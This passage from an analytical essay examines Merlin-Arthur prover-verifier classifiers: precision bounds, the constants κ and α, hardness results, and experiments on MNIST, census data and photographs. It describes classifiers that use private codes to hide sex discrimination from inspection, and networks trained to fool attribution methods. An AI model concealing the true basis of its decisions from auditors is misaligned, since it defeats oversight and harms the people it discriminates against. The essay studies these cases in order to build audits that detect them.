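Pr(M) ≥ 1/2 − 1/(n + 1),

while the true precision is 1/2. For n = 6 the bound is 0.36, and for n = 99 it is 0.49. Wäldchen and colleagues call the bound asymptotically tight because the gap shrinks to nothing as n grows. For other data it can be quite loose. In the game with pairs of consecutive numbers, where both error rates are a third, κ is 2 and the bound is 1/6, although the true precision is again 1/2.

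Calculating κ for photographs is infeasible, because even 1,000 features form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets F. The definition also requires us to know how often individual features occur in each class, which is the same information we lacked when we tried to measure precision directly. The game therefore moves the problem into κ rather than removing it. But κ depends only on the dataset and the permitted kind of feature, so if someone found a good upper limit for it, that limit would apply to every Merlin and Arthur trained on those data.

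Lemma 2.9 provides one upper limit: κ is at most K, the largest number of features that any picture contains. The reason is that features can only be crowded together if one picture has room for them. The limit depends heavily on what counts as a feature:

- If Merlin may only select a rectangular cutout of fixed size, K is roughly d, the number of pixels.
- If he may select any set of pixels, K is roughly 2^d.
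- For a text of d words in which he may select any run of consecutive words, K is at most about d², according to *Interactive Classification 3*, a post on Wäldchen's website.

Even for cutouts, the limit on κ is too high to be of much use. A picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 cutouts. If κ were 784 and α were 1, then for the bound to reach 0.85 with a completeness error of 0.05, Morgana could fool Arthur on at most about one picture in 7,400. For arbitrary sets of pixels, the limit is far too high for any test set to compensate.

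κ can actually become this large. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset with one completely red picture in one class and, in the other class, every picture in which exactly half the pixels are red. The red picture contains the red pixels of all the others. With only 4 × 4 pixels, κ is already 12,870.

This dataset is artificial, and Wäldchen and colleagues assume that in practice κ and α are "O(1)", meaning bounded above by a constant. This is too vague for a single dataset, since 10 and 1,000 are both constants, and the table above shows how much the difference matters. An upper bound is also the wrong kind of limit for α, which must not be too close to zero. They presumably mean that κ is small and α is not, and the bounds computed on handwritten digits are at least consistent with that.

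They give two reasons why a large κ might do no harm. The first is that Merlin and Arthur have to learn their code from training pictures and then use it on test pictures. A code made of intricate pixel patterns memorized in training would probably fail on the test pictures, and completeness would drop. I find this convincing for memorized patterns but not for natural categories. A network that has learned to tell fish from fruit will recognize new fish too, so the code in the example would carry over to the test set. The second reason is that a good code might be too hard to find, which is the subject of the hardness paper below.

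### Morgana only has to keep up with Merlin

Morgana doesn't have to be perfect, because she only needs to find the features that Merlin uses. α is the lower of two ratios, one for boat features and a corresponding one for island features. The boat ratio is how often Morgana gets Arthur to answer "boat" on island pictures that contain one of Merlin's successful boat features, divided by how often Merlin does so on boat pictures that contain such a feature. If Morgana succeeds in 40% of those island pictures and Merlin in 80% of those boat pictures, the ratio is 0.5.

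It doesn't matter if both provers overlook a clever feature, because Merlin can't use a feature in a code if he never finds it. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably large if Morgana's search method is at least as powerful as Merlin's, and they suggest giving her more search steps or starting points.

Suppose a picture has K possible features, only one of which would fool Arthur, and Morgana tries n of them at random. If n is much smaller than K, her chance of finding it is roughly n/K. (The paper gives K/n as a lower bound for α, but that fraction must be upside down, since more attempts can't make her weaker.) When K has 80 digits, random search will almost certainly fail, so she needs some way of telling which pixels are promising.

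Even an equally powerful Morgana can have the harder task, because she searches different pictures. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which the pictures of one class are sparse, with exactly k non-zero pixels whose values always add up to the same number s. Each sparse picture has a partner in the other class that contains the same k pixels along with many others.

Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels of a sparse picture, or any k + 1 non-zero pixels of a dense one. Arthur answers "sparse" if he sees k pixels that add up to s, "dense" if he sees k + 1 non-zero pixels, and "don't know" otherwise. With Merlin's help, Arthur is always right. But each of the k-pixel features also occurs in the dense partner, so it carries no information about the class.

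To exploit this, Morgana has to find k pixels in a dense picture that add up to s. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Merlin doesn't have to search, because a sparse picture contains only the pixels he needs. If Morgana never succeeds, the measured soundness is perfect. Someone who assumed that α was 1 would then conclude that the average precision was also 1, but it is 0.75, because half of Merlin's features have a precision of 1/2.

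We could not tell from the test results that α was tiny. To measure α, we would need pictures from one class that contain exactly the features Merlin found in the other class, and a test set of photographs has practically none.

### The auditor's position

The proposed audit of a hiring classifier depends on this comparison between the provers. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using the classifier's own past decisions as the correct classes. Wäldchen notes that completeness is then perfect by definition, because Arthur always agrees with the decisions he made from Merlin's features. The auditor therefore only has to measure how often their own Morgana can get Arthur to contradict an earlier decision.

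If the soundness error is 0.01 and the classes are balanced, the formula guarantees a precision of 0.99 at κ/α = 1, 0.91 at 10, and exactly 0.5 at 100. High precision here means that the selected attributes largely determine the company's decision, not that the decision was good.

Failing an audit like this is much stronger evidence than passing it. If Morgana often fools Arthur, the auditor has examples in which the same application contains grounds for opposite decisions. If she rarely does, Arthur may be sound, or the company may have found a code that is easy for its Merlin to use and hard for outsiders to find, as with the sparse pictures. At a minimum, I think the auditor should know how the company's Merlin searches and how much computation he uses, and give Morgana at least as much computation. This still wouldn't rule out a code designed to make her task harder than his.

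### Is it hard to exploit crowded features?

Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that if κ is hard to compute for a dataset, it is also hard for Merlin and Arthur to exploit. Wäldchen tries to prove a version of this by supposing that Merlin and Arthur conspire, and asking how hard it is for them to find the strategy that uses the least informative features while keeping completeness and soundness above fixed levels.

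The data can be represented as a graph with three groups of nodes: images in a class, images outside it, and features, called certificates. A line connects each image to every certificate it contains. Merlin assigns a certificate to every image in the class, and Arthur decides which certificates to accept. Soundness is the share of images outside the class that contain no accepted certificate. This definition assumes a perfect Morgana, who always finds an accepted certificate if the image contains one.

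The proof shows that a solution to this problem would also solve a known hard one, the densest-k-subgraph problem. There we are given a graph and have to choose k of its dots so that as many lines as possible run between them. Wäldchen translates such a graph into pictures and certificates:

- Each dot becomes a picture outside the class.
- Each line becomes two pictures in the class, and Merlin can use either of two certificates for them.
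- The honest certificate occurs only in those two pictures, so its precision is 1.
- The deceptive certificate also occurs in the two outside pictures at the ends of the line, so its precision is 1/2.

The completeness requirement is so strict that Arthur has to accept everything Merlin sends, while the soundness requirement allows at most k outside pictures to contain an accepted certificate. Merlin therefore wants to fit as many deceptive certificates as possible into k outside pictures. If each outside picture is drawn as a dot and each deceptive certificate as a line between two dots, he has to find the densest group of k dots, meaning the group with the most lines inside it. When k is 4, he can use six deceptive certificates if four dots are all connected to each other, but only three if the best four dots form a chain.

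Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves the conspirators' problem in every case. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that such algorithms exist for a huge range of problems that seem intractable.

Wäldchen also proves a limit on approximate solutions, since these might satisfy the conspirators. If m is the number of certificates, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, which he measures as 1 minus the average precision. This result assumes the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which states that it is hard to detect an unusually densely connected group of dots hidden in a random graph. In a variant of the problem, the conspirators fix how uninformative the features must be and try to fool an auditor by making soundness as high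 as possible. The factor is then about m^(1/4), but the result assumes a stronger version of the conjecture.

Ignoring constants, a factor of m^(1/8) is only 10 for 100 million certificates. If the greatest possible deception is 0.5, which corresponds to completely uninformative features, the result doesn't exclude an efficient algorithm that always achieves 0.05. Wäldchen points out that the greatest deception can exceed what completeness and soundness suggest by a factor of around m. The proven limit covers only a small part of this gap, so it doesn't guarantee that Merlin's precision is close to the value we would calculate by ignoring κ.

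The more serious limitation is that the result concerns the worst case. It shows that some datasets are hard to exploit, not that any particular dataset is. The fish and fruit have a large κ if there are enough of them, yet it is easy to see how to exploit it. Wäldchen acknowledges that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, although neural networks often do it successfully. He suggests that future work should try to prove hardness in the average case and study how features are distributed in real datasets.

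Given these caveats, his claim that Merlin's features "will be far from uninformative" is too strong. The theorem gives some reason to doubt that conspirators could always exploit a large κ, but it doesn't give a value to put into the formula. It also has no bearing on α, because it assumes a perfect Morgana. In the example with sparse pictures, computational hardness protects the conspirators. *Interactive Classification 3* more cautiously notes that the hardness result covers only the worst case, and calls the separate argument about learning "highly speculative" and unverified on real data.

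In 2026, Turan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original theory, stated that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. They used the theory to motivate their definition of a faithful explanation but did not calculate the bound in their experiments. Anyone who wants to convert measured error rates into a precision has to assume a value for κ/α, and the result is only as credible as that assumption.

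## What do the experiments on small data show?

On simple enough data, we can count how often Merlin's features occur in each class and compare their actual precision with the theorem's lower bound. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore used two small datasets. They trained a classifier on census data to discriminate by sex and checked whether Merlin could hide this discrimination. They then compared the bound with the measured precision on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels.

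### How the three players train

*Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the 2024 paper, describes the training. Each prover may show Arthur at most k pixels. In the MNIST experiments, every hidden pixel gets a brightness of 0.3, so Arthur can tell it from an empty black one. He answers with a probability for each class and one for "don't know".

Let A(z)_c be the probability that Arthur gives the correct class when he sees the selection z, and A(z)₀ the probability that he gives to "don't know". The two losses are

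- Merlin's loss: −log A(z)_c
- Morgana's loss: −log (A(z)₀ + A(z)_c)

Arthur has one loss for pixels chosen by Merlin and another for pixels chosen by Morgana. Merlin selects pixels that make the first loss small, while Morgana selects pixels that make the second large. Suppose the picture shows a boat, and Arthur assigns probability 0.2 to "boat", 0.1 to "island" and 0.7 to "don't know". If Merlin chose the pixels, Arthur's loss is 2.3 bits, because he mostly abstained. If Morgana chose them, it is only 0.15 bits, because her loss doesn't penalize abstaining. Arthur minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, with a weight of γ = 0.75 on Morgana's in the MNIST experiments.

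The training then goes as follows:

1. Arthur first learns to classify complete pictures, without any provers.
2. Merlin and Morgana each select a mask for every picture in a batch.
3. Arthur adjusts his network to reduce the weighted loss on the masked pictures.
4. If the provers are networks, they adjust too, in opposite directions.
5. After going through all the masked pictures, Arthur trains on the complete pictures again, and the cycle restarts at step 2.

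The last step presumably stops Arthur from forgetting what whole digits look like. Sharma (2022) describes this alternation between masked and complete pictures in *Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, a talk on the same work.

### Provers that search and provers that learn

Wäldchen and colleagues tried two ways for the provers to find good sets of k pixels.

The first is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which searches separately for each picture. It uses masks in which a pixel can be partly visible, as long as the visibilities add up to at most k. At each step, it finds the pixels that would help the prover most if they became slightly more visible, and moves the mask partway towards showing only those. After at most 200 steps, it shows the k most visible pixels in full and hides the rest.

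The second is a U-Net, a network originally designed to outline regions in medical images. It takes a picture and outputs a visibility value for each pixel, and only the k pixels with the highest values count. It has to learn from the training pictures which pixels tend to work, but then needs only one pass for each new picture.

The Frank-Wolfe Merlin needs the correct class of every picture, including test pictures, because his loss depends on it. His completeness therefore measures whether k pixels can convince Arthur of the correct class when Merlin is given that class. To use this Merlin on an unlabelled picture, we would first need a guess at the class from somewhere else.

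Wäldchen and colleagues combined the provers in four ways:

| Setup | Merlin | Morgana |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | Frank-Wolfe | Frank-Wolfe |
| Networks | U-Net | U-Net |
| Hybrid | U-Net | Frank-Wolfe |
| Class networks | The U-Net for the correct class | Whichever U-Net for a wrong class is most convincing |

The hybrid addresses a weakness of the U-Net Morgana, which has little to learn from when Arthur becomes hard to fool, so its training diverges. If Arthur later develops a new flaw, the U-Net needs time to recover before it can exploit that flaw. A Frank-Wolfe Morgana can find the flaw immediately because it searches each image from scratch.

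### Hiding discrimination in census data

Researchers normally use the census dataset to predict income. Wäldchen and colleagues made sex the class instead, so the "correct" decision is to accept every man and reject every woman, as a discriminatory employer might. They removed "marital status" and "relationship", which strongly indicate sex, and a column without meaningful information. This left 11 attributes, including sex itself. They balanced the data between men and women, using 19,564 people for training and 9,826 for testing.

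Merlin could show Arthur one attribute per person and paid a penalty β whenever he showed "sex". This gave him a reason to pass on a person's sex without revealing that the decision depended on it. Both provers were Frank-Wolfe optimisers, and Arthur was a small network with about 23,000 adjustable numbers. The poster by Wäldchen and colleagues gives the results:

| Weight γ on Morgana's loss | Penalty β | What Merlin shows | Completeness | Soundness |
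|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Sex" | 100% | Not required |
| 0 | 3.5 | Other attributes, such as "hours per week" and "education" | 100% | Not required |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "Sex" | 100% | 90.62% |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other attributes | 45% | 90.11% |

In the second row, Merlin and Arthur use a private code. They might agree that "hours per week" stands for a man and "education" for a woman, whatever the values are. The values alone don't explain the result, since an ordinary network that saw every attribute except sex identified sex only 75% of the time. Someone who inspected Merlin's selections would conclude that the company cared about working hours and education.

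Morgana breaks this code by swapping the two attributes. So once Arthur trains against her, Merlin does better by showing "sex" and accepting the penalty, which makes the discrimination visible. When the penalty rises to 10, Merlin hides "sex" again, but Arthur can then decide correctly for fewer than half of the applicants.

The poster overstates this last outcome by describing it as effectively ending the discrimination. Arthur can abstain, so 45% is not the same as guessing. If the attributes that convinced him were equally common among men and women, and the players had no way around this, Morgana could fool him about as often as Merlin convinces him. She fooled him for only about 10% of applicants, so he was probably still discriminating, using attributes that correlate with sex.

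This correlation matters more when "relationship" and "marital status" are available. With the same penalty of 10, completeness was 71%, mostly because Merlin showed "relationship". Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this agrees with their theory, since the attribute is informative about sex. The game can show that a decision rests on "relationship", but someone still has to decide whether that is a form of sex discrimination and whether a company may use the attribute.

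Wäldchen and colleagues saved the model after each of 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and reported the one with the highest completeness among those with at least 90% soundness. This explains why both soundness figures are barely above 90%. In the third row, Arthur could have achieved 100% on both completeness and soundness by answering only when he saw "sex" and abstaining otherwise. Training didn't produce this strategy, at least not in the epoch they reported.

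### The same disguise against heat maps

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues tested six methods that score each attribute's relevance after the decision, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Guided Backpropagation. An ordinary network with access to "sex" identified it perfectly, and all six methods gave "sex" the highest score. Without access to it, the network reached the 75% mentioned above, and the methods mainly highlighted "education" and "hours per week".

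They then gave the network access to "sex" again but changed its training objective. It still had to predict sex, but it was also rewarded for a low relevance score on "sex" and high scores on everything else. Its accuracy was about 98%, yet "sex" no longer stood out in the scores with any of the six methods.

The experiment shows that a developer who knows which method the auditor will use can train a network to defeat it. It doesn't show that one network can deceive all six methods at once, because it used a newly trained network for each method. An auditor could also catch these networks more simply, by changing only the "sex" entry in each application and seeing whether the decision changes. This is easy with 11 columns, but in a photograph no single pixel corresponds to "boat" or "water".

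Merlin can't use the same trick, because Arthur decides from the selection itself. Merlin could hide the reason only by using a code that Morgana fails to break.

### Digits with and without Morgana

On MNIST, Wäldchen and colleagues first measured how much Merlin and Arthur cheat when there is no Morgana. They used the digits 1 to 5 and masks of 1 to 32 pixels. Their measure, the *cooperative information*, is

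I_coop = max(0, H(class | feature) − [H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(C − 1)]),

where P_e is Arthur's error rate and C is the number of classes. The first term is how uncertain the class remains if we know only that a picture contains the feature. The part in square brackets is the most uncertainty that Arthur can have, given how rarely he is wrong. If the first is larger, the difference must come from Merlin's choice of feature.

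Suppose Merlin's features leave 1.2 bits of uncertainty about which of the five digits an image shows, but Arthur is wrong only 5% of the time. Arthur's uncertainty is then at most 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.39 bits, so at least 0.8 bits must have reached him through a code.

Without Morgana, Arthur made very few errors even with the smallest masks, although the features were uninformative. When Morgana was added, the cooperative information fell to zero in the runs where soundness was above 95%. In this setting Arthur made more errors with small masks, as Sharma also reports. Without a code, a few pixels often aren't enough to identify a digit.

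On these digits, Merlin's features were about as informative as those chosen by established highlighting methods, which Wäldchen and colleagues included as a sanity check. The game's advantage is that its features come with error rates from which one can calculate a bound.

### Comparing the bound with measured precision

Testing the theorem required two classes at a time, so Wäldchen and colleagues paired the digits 2 with 4 and 6 with 9, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They used masks of 1 to 64 pixels. For each setup, they measured completeness and soundness on the test pictures and calculated the lower bound on precision, assuming that κ and α are both about 1. They then estimated the actual precision by looking for other pictures with the same values at the selected pixels.

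This is possible because small features recur in MNIST. The digits are centred on a plain black background, so different pictures often match at the same positions. In two published examples, a feature Merlin selected from a 4 occurs in 13 pictures, all of them 4s, and a feature he selected from a 2 occurs in 16 pictures, all of them 2s.

These counts are small for judging a single feature. Merlin took the feature from one of the 13 pictures, which leaves 12 as evidence. Even if the true chance of finding a 4 were only 0.78, all 12 would be 4s about 5% of the time. The average over thousands of features is much more reliable, provided enough of them recur.

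The bound was close to the measured precision for larger masks but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tends to stop recognizing one of the two digits when he sees few pixels. Suppose he correctly identifies 95% of the 6s from Merlin's selection but only 20% of the 9s, and Morgana fools him 1% of the time. The bound is then only 0.15, even if every feature is perfectly precise, because it uses the worse class. Wäldchen and colleagues considered training Arthur to treat both classes equally, but completeness is a property of the whole dataset and is hard to calculate from one batch of images.

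The bound was tightest when both provers used the same method. In the hybrid setup, Merlin has to apply a rule he learned from the training pictures, while Morgana can search each test picture directly. He therefore convinces Arthur less often than an optimiser would, which lowers completeness and thus the bound. Morgana may also be better than Merlin at finding convincing features, in which case α is above 1 and the assumed value is too pessimistic.

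Using "the same method" for both provers doesn't guarantee that they are equally strong, however. The training settings list a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the Merlin network and 10⁻⁶ for the Morgana network, so Morgana's updates were scaled down by a factor of 100 relative to Merlin's. This may have been necessary to keep training stable, but it makes it less clear that Morgana could keep up with Merlin. The example command in the code that Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues released gives both networks the same rate. Testing a trained Arthur against a newly trained Morgana, as Anil and colleagues did with their verifier, would help show whether the original Morgana was too weak.

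### Unstable training

Training three players with conflicting aims doesn't necessarily converge. Over ten training runs, the results varied a lot with small masks and much less with larger ones. If the mask is large enough, Arthur can be almost perfectly complete and sound, and no player has a reason to change strategy. With a small mask, more completeness means less soundness, and Wäldchen and colleagues saw Arthur drift back and forth between the two during training. Setting γ above 0.5 made training more stable by pushing him towards soundness.

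The class networks were another attempt at stability, but they were much less stable than the ordinary U-Nets. Each one is a U-Net trained to convince Arthur that every picture belongs to its own class, whether or not it does. Even when Arthur can't be fooled, the network can still learn from the pictures that do belong to its class. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that because each network both helps and deceives Arthur, it reacts more strongly when he shifts between completeness and soundness.

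They argue that training doesn't have to be stable, because their theorem doesn't require an equilibrium. If the players get worse later, one can keep an earlier version and calculate the bound for that. This is correct, but choosing the version that did best on the test images makes its error rates look too good, so one should measure them again on new images. The MNIST results avoid this problem because they always evaluated after 12 rounds of training. They don't know whether training would remain stable on more complicated data, and suggest borrowing techniques from other fields that train networks against each other.

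### Do the results support the assumption about κ and α?

The experiments are compatible with κ and α being close to 1, but they test this only weakly. If any feature occurs in both classes, κ is at least 1, so 1 is the most favourable value possible. This is because κ is the largest value of the ratio in its definition over all sets F, and the ratio is exactly 1 when F contains only that feature, since every picture that counts then contains it.

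The comparison on MNIST could have refuted the assumption if the measured precision had been clearly below the bound. A precision above the bound is much less informative, because it is compatible with different values of κ/α. For example, if both error rates are 1%, the bound is 0.98 when κ/α is 1 and 0.90 when it is 10, and a measured precision of 0.99 is above both.

Large masks make the comparison even less informative. The more pixels a feature contains, the fewer pictures share it, and a feature that occurs in only one picture has a counted precision of 1 regardless of its content. The bound is also close to 1 with large masks because Arthur makes few errors, so the two values almost inevitably agree once features stop recurring. We can measure precision much better with small masks, but the bound is then too loose for us to learn much about κ.

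κ also describes the worst set of features in the dataset, while each run tests only the features that one Merlin happened to use. What the runs do suggest is that ordinary training on these digits didn't lead Merlin and Arthur to exploit crowded features to any great extent. This is useful to know, since the theory can't rule it out. But it doesn't tell us what a company could achieve if it deliberately searched for such features.

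In the census experiment, κ is at most 11 because each person has only 11 single attributes. One run had 100% completeness and 90.62% soundness. If both classes did equally well and Morgana was perfect, the bound for that run is 0.91 when κ is 1, but only 0.49 when κ is 11, which guarantees nothing about how informative the features are. Merlin was in fact showing "sex", whose precision is 1 because it is the class itself. Even for a table this small, the guarantee depends on assuming a favourable κ or getting the soundness error well below 9%.

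Results for two pairs of digits don't carry over to other data, because κ is different for each dataset and kind of feature. Having only two classes also makes Arthur's task easier, because Morgana has only one wrong answer to argue for. When Wäldchen and colleagues trained on more classes, Merlin generally needed larger masks for the same precision. Larger masks allow many more possible features per image, which raises the theoretical limit on κ. They also make it harder to find recurring features for checking the result.

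## Why does the game break down on the pixels of natural images?

Photographs are much harder than handwritten digits, and according to Turan and colleagues, nobody had yet applied prover-verifier games to high-dimensional images. In 2026 they did so with Pixel-MAC, a Merlin-Arthur classifier whose provers select pixels. They used it as a baseline for their own version of the game, which uses concepts instead of pixels. Pixel-MAC did well on computer-rendered scenes and badly on photographs.

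They tested it on five datasets:

- **CLEVR-Hans3** contains rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, 128 × 128 pixels each, in three classes. A rule about the objects defines each class, such as "a small cube and a small metal sphere".
- **CLEVR-Hans7** has the same kind of scenes in seven classes.
- **CIFAR-100** has 60,000 tiny photographs, 32 × 32 pixels each, in 100 categories.
- **ImageNet-1k** has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which Turan and colleagues scaled to 224 × 224 pixels.
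- **COCOLogic** also consists of photographs, but its classes are logical rules about which objects appear together.

Arthur was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, already trained to classify whole pictures. Merlin and Morgana were U-Nets that selected the highest-scoring pixels, as in some of the MNIST experiments. All three networks then trained together, with equal weight on Merlin's and Morgana's losses.

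The results below are percentages averaged over 20 training runs for each CLEVR-Hans dataset and 10 for each of the others. The last column is the accuracy of an ordinary network that sees the whole picture, a ResNet-18 for the rendered scenes and the larger ResNet-50 for the photographs.

| Dataset | Completeness | Soundness | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.59 | 99.99 | 97.87 |
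| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.61 | 99.88 | 98.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.27 | 96.31 | 81.45 |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.06 | 99.65 | 76.01 |
| COCOLogic | 42.57 | 97.70 | 65.80 |

Turan and colleagues write that Pixel-MAC "either fails entirely or performs poorly" on the photographs. It still does far better than guessing, which would be right 1% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. But the guaranteed precision can't exceed completeness, so for a typical CIFAR-100 class it is at most about 0.15, which is too low to be a useful guarantee.

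Soundness stayed high, which suggests that Arthur mostly abstained. On CIFAR-100, Morgana got him to name a wrong class for only 3.7% of the pictures, although she was trained to do so. Merlin was trained to do the opposite, so he should rarely have misled Arthur more often. If so, Arthur abstained on roughly 81% of Merlin's selections, much like a verifier that always answers "don't know". Alternatively, Morgana's network may have trained badly, in which case the soundness score is too high. The CIFAR-100 runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points for completeness and 4 for soundness.

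### Are there simply too many pixels?

Turan and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to high dimensionality. The number of possible masks grows very fast with the number of features. There were only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns of the census table, but there are about 5 × 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 picture. A computer testing a billion masks per second would need around 10⁴⁴ years for a single picture.

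This rules out a perfect Morgana, but it doesn't explain the low completeness. The provers don't try masks one by one. They learn which pixels are worth showing, and that can work in an enormous space, as the rendered scenes demonstrate:

| Dataset | Pixels per picture | Mask size | Share shown | Digits in the number of possible masks | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 and 7 | 16,384 | 1,500 | 9.2% | About 2,180 | 96.59 and 97.61 |
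| ImageNet-1k | 50,176 | 1,000 | 2.0% | About 2,130 | 35.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% | 61 | 15.27 |

CIFAR-100 has the worst result of these datasets, although it would be the easiest if the number of pixels or masks were decisive. It has fewer possible masks than MNIST with 50 pixels.

The number of classes, which mattered on MNIST, doesn't explain the pattern either. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and more than twice the completeness. COCOLogic has about as many classes as CLEVR-Hans7, but its completeness is 55 points lower. Part of that gap arises because COCOLogic is a harder task, on which even the ResNet-50 gets only 66% right. Pixel-MAC reaches about two thirds of the ResNet-50's accuracy on COCOLogic, compared with 99% of the ordinary network's accuracy on the rendered scenes.

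The absolute size of the mask probably explains why CIFAR-100 did worse than ImageNet. Spread evenly over the picture, 1,000 pixels make a thumbnail of about 32 × 32, the size of an entire CIFAR-100 photograph. A mask of 32 pixels makes a thumbnail smaller than 6 × 6. If Merlin instead puts all 32 pixels in one place, he can show only a patch of about the same size. Such a patch is probably too small to tell 100 kinds of animals, plants and objects apart. If so, the game should produce low completeness.

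This explanation is weaker for ImageNet and COCOLogic, because 1,000 pixels is not much less than the 1,500 that suffice for the rendered scenes. Visual variety probably matters here. A metal sphere looks much the same in every CLEVR-Hans scene, so Arthur can learn to recognize it from a highlight and a bit of its edge. A coffee mug in a photograph can have any colour or pattern, and can be half hidden behind a newspaper. Arthur has to recognize all these mugs from fragments and reject every fragment of another object that Morgana can pass off as part of a mug.

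The experiments on rendered scenes and photographs differed in more than visual variety. The share of the picture shown was three to five times larger for the rendered scenes, and Turan and colleagues trained the networks differently. We therefore can't tell from these five results how much each factor contributed.

### Training on masks that Arthur never sees

The provers' choice is discrete, since each pixel is either shown or hidden. Neural networks learn by making small adjustments that reduce their loss, and this doesn't work for a discrete choice. If a prover raises a pixel's score slightly, the set of highest-scoring pixels usually stays the same, so Arthur's answer doesn't change and the prover learns nothing from the adjustment.

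The usual way around this is to train the provers on soft masks, in which pixels can be partly visible. Wäldchen and colleagues did this for the U-Nets on MNIST. A simple example with four pixels, of which Merlin may show two, illustrates the problem with it:

1. Merlin's network gives the pixels visibilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.
2. To update Merlin, the training procedure calculates Arthur's answer to a picture in which the third pixel is half visible. If that pixel is the one that distinguishes a wolf from a dog, the answer is correct and Merlin's loss is low.
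3. To update Arthur, the procedure shows the two most visible pixels in full and hides the other two. The third pixel disappears, and Arthur can no longer tell which animal it is.

Merlin's loss thus rewards him for a mask other than the one Arthur gets. The two masks can differ greatly on a real picture, because a budget of 32 fully visible pixels is also enough to show all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-100 picture at about 3% visibility each. Pixel-MAC penalized both provers for the total visibility of their masks, but the penalty is the same for 32 fully visible pixels as for 1,024 faint ones. If Merlin learned to show the whole picture very faintly, the 32 highest scores would be almost arbitrary.

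This is a realistic worry because networks can classify images well from dimmed pixels. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) tested COMET, a method that dims the unimportant pixels instead of removing them, by inverting its masks so that the supposedly important pixels were the dim ones. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a dataset like CIFAR-100 but with ten classes, it was 94.4% with the original masks and 95.1% with the inverted ones. On ImageNet it was 70.9% with the original masks and 69.7% with the inverted ones. But when Vandenhirtz and Vogt blacked out all but the 40% most important pixels in photographs of ten everyday categories, COMET gave its original answer only 60% of the time.

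Soft masks can't be the whole explanation for Pixel-MAC's failure, because the MNIST networks trained successfully with them, and so did the concept version of the game, even on CIFAR-100. The mismatch could still be worse for photographs, where a faint copy of the whole picture contains far more useful detail than 32 clear pixels. Measuring how often Arthur is right with Merlin's soft masks would test this, but Turan and colleagues report completeness only for hard masks. If Arthur did much better with the soft masks, the mismatch would be a large part of the problem.

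Training three networks against each other adds further difficulties. Pixel-MAC uses a U-Net for Morgana, and on MNIST the training of this type of prover diverged once Arthur became hard to fool. Arthur may also have adapted too slowly. He started as a classifier of whole pictures and had to learn to classify pictures that were 97% or 98% blank, but his learning rate on the photographs was only a hundredth of the provers'. It was a tenth of theirs on the rendered scenes and the same as Merlin's on MNIST. Learning rates for different types of network aren't directly comparable, but Arthur's low rate is another reason not to attribute the whole difference to the pictures.

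### Drawing with the mask

Hidden pixels leave a blank area, so Arthur can see the shape of the mask as well as the pixels inside it. This lets Merlin draw with the mask. He could select a triangle of pixels from a plain blue sky, and Arthur would see a blue sail on a blank background, even if the picture contained no sail. The cat-shaped patch surrounded by noise has the same effect.

But the blue triangle is only a set of sky pixels, so the drawing is a private code that Morgana can break by cutting the same triangle from the sky above an island. In an older method without a hostile prover, the masks created features that weren't in the original picture. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute this problem to the method's lack of robustness against Morgana.

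But breaking the code also makes honest proofs harder. Many photographs contain large plain areas, such as sky, water or walls, from which Morgana can cut almost any silhouette, so Arthur has to stop trusting outlines that coincide with the edge of the mask. He then has to distrust the outline even when an honest Merlin selects exactly the pixels of a real sail, because he can't tell it from a drawn one. To prove that the sail has an edge, Merlin has to show pixels on both sides of it, which uses up his budget faster. With 32 pixels, he can prove very little of an outline this way.

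Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the low completeness on photographs. Pixel-MAC was almost perfectly complete and sound on the rendered scenes, which also have a plain background. Perhaps 1,500 pixels are enough there to show real edges, shading and reflections, which Morgana can't reproduce by selecting pixels from a bare floor.

### Good scores would still be hard to check

Even if someone solved the training problems and reached 90% completeness on CIFAR-100, we couldn't check the precision of Merlin's features by counting, the way we can on MNIST, because the same feature would almost never appear twice.

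A rough calculation shows why counting is hopeless. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so suppose that 32 pixels vary only as much as 10 independent ones would, and that another photograph has a 1 in 20 chance of matching each of those 10. The chance that it matches all of them is then about 1 in 10 trillion, and CIFAR-100 has only 60,000 photographs.

Better training wouldn't solve this, because the problem remains even where the game works. A feature of 1,500 pixels from a CLEVR-Hans scene will practically never recur either, since a slight shift of an object or a light changes most of the values. To turn the excellent scores into a guarantee, we have to assume a value for κ/α. For CLEVR-Hans3, if every class did as well as the average, the guaranteed precision would be 0.96 at κ/α = 100, 0.87 at 1,000 and 0.28 at 10,000. The tiny soundness error allows for much larger values of κ/α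 than the MNIST or census results did. However, when Merlin can choose any 1,500 pixels, the only proven upper limit on κ has about 2,180 digits.

### What can a person learn from scattered pixels?

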